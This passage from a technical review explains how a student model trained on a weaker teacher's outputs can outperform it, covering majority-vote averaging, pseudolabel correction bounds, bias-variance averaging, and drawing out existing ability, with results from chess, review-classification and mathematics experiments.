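| Answer | Scattered errors | Systematic error |
|---|---|---|
| 25 (correct) | 40% | 40% |
| 15 | 10% | 60% |
| 10, 20, 30, 35, 40 | 10% each | 0% |

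A student that trains on enough of these attempts learns how often each answer occurs. If it samples answers in those proportions, it is right 40% of the time, just like its teacher. If it always gives the most likely answer, it is right every time in the scattered case, even though the teacher is wrong 60% of the time. In the systematic case, the most likely answer is 15, so the student is always wrong.

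Zhang, Zhu and colleagues proved the general result in *Transcendence* (2024) for a student with unlimited data. A student trained on several experts learns the average of their answer distributions. Sampling from that average can never beat the best expert, but sampling at a low temperature can, because it favours the most likely answer, like a majority vote. Low-temperature sampling can also beat a single expert that is right except when it occasionally picks an answer uniformly at random.

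How much this helps depends on how many problems have scattered errors. Suppose the teacher solves each of 100 problems in 40% of its attempts. If its errors are scattered on 55 problems and systematic on the other 45, the student solves 55. If they are scattered on only 30, the student solves 30, which is worse than the teacher's 40%.

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on chess. They trained small models on human games, with the players' ratings capped at 1000, 1300 or 1500. At a temperature near zero, the 1000 and 1300 models played at a rating of about 1500, well above anyone they had learned from. The improvement came mostly from a small number of positions, which fits the idea that players blunder in different ways and that a vote removes the blunders. But the 1500 model did not surpass the players it learned from, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to less variety in the stronger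 players' moves.

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), simulated experts write sentences about invented people and places. Each expert knows a random 20% of the facts and has false beliefs about the rest. A GPT-2 student trained on sentences from 100 experts completed over 80% of the facts correctly when it gave its likeliest answer. The experts' errors were independent by design, but Abreu and colleagues note that real non-experts often share misconceptions, which a vote can't remove. A student can still outperform the experts if they write mostly about what they know. But in plain weak fine-tuning, a single teacher attempts every problem, including those it can't solve.

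Averaging helps less in the mathematics experiments. A teacher that gives its most likely answer already benefits from the vote. In the example with 100 problems, it would solve 55 by itself, and the student couldn't beat it by averaging. Yuan and colleagues had their teachers write one greedy solution per problem, so the student didn't have several attempts at the same problem to average. It might still average over similar problems, for example if the teacher misread "twice" in one question and read it correctly in several others.

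A written solution from greedy decoding need not end in the likeliest final answer, because many differently worded solutions can lead to the same answer. Sampling several solutions and counting their answers comes closer to the theory. Shi and colleagues did this with ten solutions per problem and found that answers with more agreement were more often right, so at least some of their teachers' errors must have been scattered. Because a program counted the answers before the student was trained, the result is good evidence that voting improves the training data but gives little evidence about whether a student can do the same by itself.

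### Treating similar problems alike

A student could also correct errors that aren't random. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, assume that the teacher gives each input one fixed label, right or wrong. Suppose most inputs with wrong labels have similar inputs, or neighbours, with right labels. A student that tends to treat neighbours alike can't reproduce the wrong labels without also getting many of the right ones wrong, so it fits the training data better by ignoring the teacher's mistakes. Lang and colleagues call this pseudolabel correction. They also describe a related effect, coverage expansion, in which the student does well on inputs the teacher left unlabelled by extending what it learned from their neighbours.

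A teacher might handle "twice as many" correctly in simple sentences but overlook "twice" in "five more than twice as many". A student that learns the correct reading from the simple sentences and applies it everywhere would correct the mistake. If the teacher always overlooks "twice", its solutions to the simpler problems are wrong too, and the student learns to misread the word.

The theory covers tasks with a fixed set of labels. Let $S_i$ be the inputs whose true label is $i$ and that the teacher has labelled. For a student $f$, the bound for pseudolabel correction is

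$$\mathrm{err}(f,y\mid S_i)\;\le\;\mathrm{err}(f,\tilde y\mid S_i)+\alpha_i\left(1-\tfrac{3}{2}c\right)+\frac{2\alpha_i}{1-2\alpha_i}\,P\big(\overline{R(f)}\mid S_i\big).$$

The terms are:

- $\mathrm{err}(f,y\mid S_i)$, the share of these inputs that the student gets wrong;
- $\mathrm{err}(f,\tilde y\mid S_i)$, the share on which the student disagrees with the teacher;
- $\alpha_i$, the teacher's error rate, which must be below one half;
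- $P(\overline{R(f)}\mid S_i)$, the share of inputs to which the student gives a different label from at least one neighbour;
- $c$, the expansion, which measures how well right labels surround wrong ones.

The definition of $c$ uses the group of inputs that the teacher labelled correctly and for which the student gets both the input and all its neighbours right. If this group makes up a fraction $p$ of the inputs the teacher labelled correctly, its neighbours must include more than a fraction $cp$ of the inputs the teacher labelled wrongly. This must hold for every student that training could produce whose group is above a minimum size.

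Suppose the teacher is wrong on 20% of the inputs, the student disagrees with it on 20%, and the student always treats neighbours alike. With $c = 0.9$, the bound on the student's error is 0.20 + 0.20 × (1 − 1.35), or 13%, so the student must be better than its teacher. With $c = 0.5$, the bound is 25%, which doesn't guarantee an improvement. For the bound to guarantee one, the student has to stay fairly close to the teacher's labels and be consistent across similar inputs, and the teacher's mistakes must have plenty of correctly labelled neighbours.

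Lang and colleagues checked these conditions on film reviews. Their teacher was a crude rule that labelled a review positive if "incredible" appeared in it more often than "horrible", and negative if it appeared less often. The neighbours were paraphrases. On negative reviews, the estimated expansion was 0.85, and the student mislabelled 4% while the rule mislabelled 11%. On positive reviews, the estimated expansion was only 0.50, and the student mislabelled 35% while the rule mislabelled 33%. The bound calculated from these measurements predicted improvement on negative reviews but not on positive ones. Where the rule gave no label, the student was wrong on 16% of negative reviews and 29% of positive ones, much better than guessing.

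Nobody seems to have measured expansion on written mathematical solutions. It would be hard, since someone would first have to decide which problems or half-finished solutions count as neighbours. The theory also requires the teacher's error rate to be below one half, and many of the teachers in this research don't meet that condition if the whole solution is treated as the label. Gemma 2B, for example, was wrong on about three quarters of GSM8K and nearly nine tenths of MATH. The theory may fit single reasoning steps better, because even a weak teacher gets many of those right.

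Shi and colleagues attribute the harm from strict filtering to a loss of coverage expansion, but they measured neither the neighbours nor the student's consistency. Their results are therefore compatible with the theory but do not test it.

A student's correction of its teacher's mistakes can also be temporary. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) studied a small two-layer network that learned from a weaker linear one on artificial, image-like data. With plenty of data, the student learned the features that determine the label before it fitted the teacher's mistakes, and its error on new inputs fell almost to zero. When Oh and colleagues kept training the student until it reproduced every label, its error rose to about the teacher's level. In the original experiments by Burns and colleagues, students in reward modelling also got better and then worse. A similar test for mathematics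 would track a student's accuracy throughout training, separately for problems the teacher got right and wrong.

### The average of many possible teachers

A weak teacher trained on different examples or from a different random start would make somewhat different mistakes. A student may do better than its teacher by learning what these possible teachers have in common.

Suppose the true value of a number is 10, and a teacher is equally likely to predict 8 or 12. The teacher's squared error is 4 either way, while a student that predicts the average of the two, 10, has no error. If the teacher is instead equally likely to predict 11 or 15, its squared error is 1 or 25, with a mean of 13. A student that predicts the average of those two predictions, which is also 13, has a squared error of 9. Averaging removes the 4 that came from chance, called the variance. It can't remove the remaining 9,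 the squared bias, because all the possible teachers tend to predict too high.

Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, proved a general inequality of this kind, which they first released in May 2025:

$$\text{student error} \;\le\; \text{teacher error} - \text{misfit} + \epsilon.$$

The errors are averages over the randomness of training, and the misfit measures how far the student's predictions are from the teacher's. In the second example, the student's error of 9 equals the teacher's error of 13 minus a misfit of 4. The remainder $\epsilon$ is zero when the student predicts the average of all the teachers that could have led to that same student. The student therefore gains by differing from its particular teacher only if it differs in the direction of this average.

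Xu and colleagues show that a student with only one teacher can still find the average over teachers in a form of linear regression, if the student is very large and has too few examples to identify its particular teacher. In their experiments with language models, on two-class tasks and reward modelling, combining the predictions of several teachers lowered the students' loss, mainly by reducing variance. But on the product reviews, for which they measured bias and variance separately, much more of the loss came from bias, which averaging over teachers would not remove.

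A student can beat its teacher without being larger. In *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026), teacher and student are linear models with the same capacity and training rule, and both train until they fit their data exactly. The student beats the teacher when the number of teacher-labelled examples is in a suitable range. With too few examples, the student learns too little of the teacher's useful signal, and with too many, it also reproduces the teacher's noise. An intermediate number can leave out more of the noise than of the signal. Depending on the data, the suitable range can instead cover every number of examples up to the number of input dimensions, or split into two ranges.

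When Zeinalpour and Najafi gave the student more features than the teacher, the result depended on whether examples or features were scarcer. When examples were scarcer, the student still lost its advantage if it trained on too many of them. When features were scarcer, the student needed a minimum number of them to beat the teacher, and extra examples helped. Zeinalpour and Najafi cite a 2025 study by Busbridge and colleagues in which language-model students also lost their advantage when trained on large numbers of teacher-labelled examples.

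An experiment in mathematics could test this by training the same student on more and more of a weak teacher's solutions and checking whether its lead over the teacher grows and then shrinks. The experiments so far can't answer the question because their filters changed the number of solutions along with their accuracy and difficulty. The proofs concern simple models, and Xu and colleagues' experiments concern single labels. Neither covers a student that writes whole solutions, where one wrong step can spoil everything after it.

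### Drawing out what the student can already do

A pretrained model may fail to solve a problem it is capable of solving because it stops too early, skips steps or never states an answer. Training on a teacher's solutions could teach it to work in steps and finish with an answer, using mathematics it already learned in pretraining. If so, mistakes in the solutions matter little as long as the model doesn't learn to repeat them.

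The account leads to different predictions from those that would hold if the student learned correct answers from the teacher's data:

| Test | If training draws out existing ability | If the student learns correct answers from the data |
|---|---|---|
| Train on wrong solutions only | Works almost as well as correct solutions | Mostly fails, since the correct answers are missing |
| Train on problems the student already solves | Works about as well as new problems | Helps little, since the answers aren't new |
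| Compare with the untrained student under a good prompt | Training adds little | Training can add a lot |
| Look at problems that only the teacher could solve | The student still fails on them | The student can learn to solve them |

Llama 2 70B did better with four of Gemma's solutions in its prompt than after training on 7,000 of them, which supports the explanation that the student already had the ability. Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) test the first two predictions most directly in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*. They had Qwen3-4B write 16 solutions to each of 3,000 competition-style problems, of which 22,222 were correct and 25,778 were wrong. They then trained copies of each student on either the correct solutions or the wrong ones. On five mathematics tests, training on the wrong solutions produced 94.7% of the gain from training on the correct ones.

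Averaging can't easily explain why students improve after learning from wrong solutions. A vote among solutions that are all wrong never produces the right answer, yet the students improved even on the training problems. The pretrained Qwen3-4B student went from 13.1% to 34.6% on those problems after learning from wrong solutions, and to 36.4% after learning from correct ones. Training on mathematics also helped in other subjects. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct averaged 25.7% on tests of science, general knowledge and programming before training, 32.2% after learning from correct solutions and 31.3% after learning from wrong ones. Wrong answers to mathematics problems seem unlikely to teach a model programming, but they could well teach it to reason for longer.

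To test the second prediction, Yu and colleagues selected problems that a student had solved in at least seven of eight attempts, which gave 444 problems for the pretrained Qwen3-8B and 643 for Qwen3-14B. Each student trained on many solutions to its own easy problems and did about as well on the mathematics tests as it had after training on the 3,000 random problems. The number of different problems also made little difference. Students trained on 128 attempts at each of 500 problems did about as well as those trained on four attempts at each of 16,000.

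These results are strong evidence that much of the gain comes from ability the student already had, but they have limits. Wrong solutions can contain many correct steps, so a student could still learn some mathematics from them. They also come disproportionately from problems that are hard for the teacher, and the extra difficulty may have made up for some of the errors. Qwen3-4B had already been trained to reason, so it was probably more accurate than even its larger students were before fine-tuning. Wrong solutions from a teacher that is weaker than its students may be much worse.

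Yuan and colleagues' results suggest that they are. These are the MATH scores of their students after training on only the wrong or only the correct traces:

| Student | Teacher | Before training | Wrong traces only | Correct traces only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-7B | 1.5B | 60.2% | 70.2% | 79.0% |
| 14B | 7B | 62.2% | 78.2% | 80.8% |
| 32B | 14B | 60.4% | 83.2% | 83.8% |

Training on wrong traces gave 97% as much gain as training on correct ones with the 14B teacher, 86% with the 7B teacher and 53% with the 1.5B teacher. A more accurate teacher's wrong solutions are probably sound for most of their length, so the wrong final answer matters less. Yuan and colleagues used training sets of different sizes, so some of the difference may come from the amount of data.

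The 70.2% in the first row is about what the Math-7B model scores before fine-tuning when it is prompted without a chat template, so training on wrong traces may have helped no more than a better prompt would. Correct traces raised the student's score more, but not above what reinforcement learning on its own attempts achieved, so that gain may not come from new knowledge either.

The idea that training draws out ability the student already has doesn't explain why training sometimes does harm. Gemma's solutions made Llama 2 70B worse, and the 0.5B teacher's traces made the Math-7B student worse. If students learned only how to present an answer, poor mathematics in the solutions shouldn't matter so much. Students probably copy some of the content too.

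A better score also doesn't prove that a student has learned to write valid reasoning. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) describes models trained on grade-school reasoning traces that had been swapped between unrelated problems. These models correctly answered 82% of problems of a familiar kind but never wrote a valid trace. Even models trained on valid traces wrote invalid ones for 31.6% of their correct answers on the hardest problems. The paper notes that useful reasoning may still have taken place inside the model.

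Testing the last prediction in the table requires comparing individual test items. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) groups test items by whether the weak teacher was right and whether the strong model was right once its ability had been drawn out as fully as possible. The trained students got 42.2% right in a group where that strong model had been wrong, which drawing out existing ability can't explain. The paper concludes that students gain both from their own ability and from knowledge that only the teacher had. Students also gained less when they were more similar to their teachers, and some of this relationship remained after allowing for the difference in accuracy. But these were classification tasks, where a student can get an item right just by changing its guess. A lucky guess is much less likely in mathematics, so the same comparison would be more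 informative there. It would require testing a well-prompted student, its weak teacher and the trained student on the same problems.
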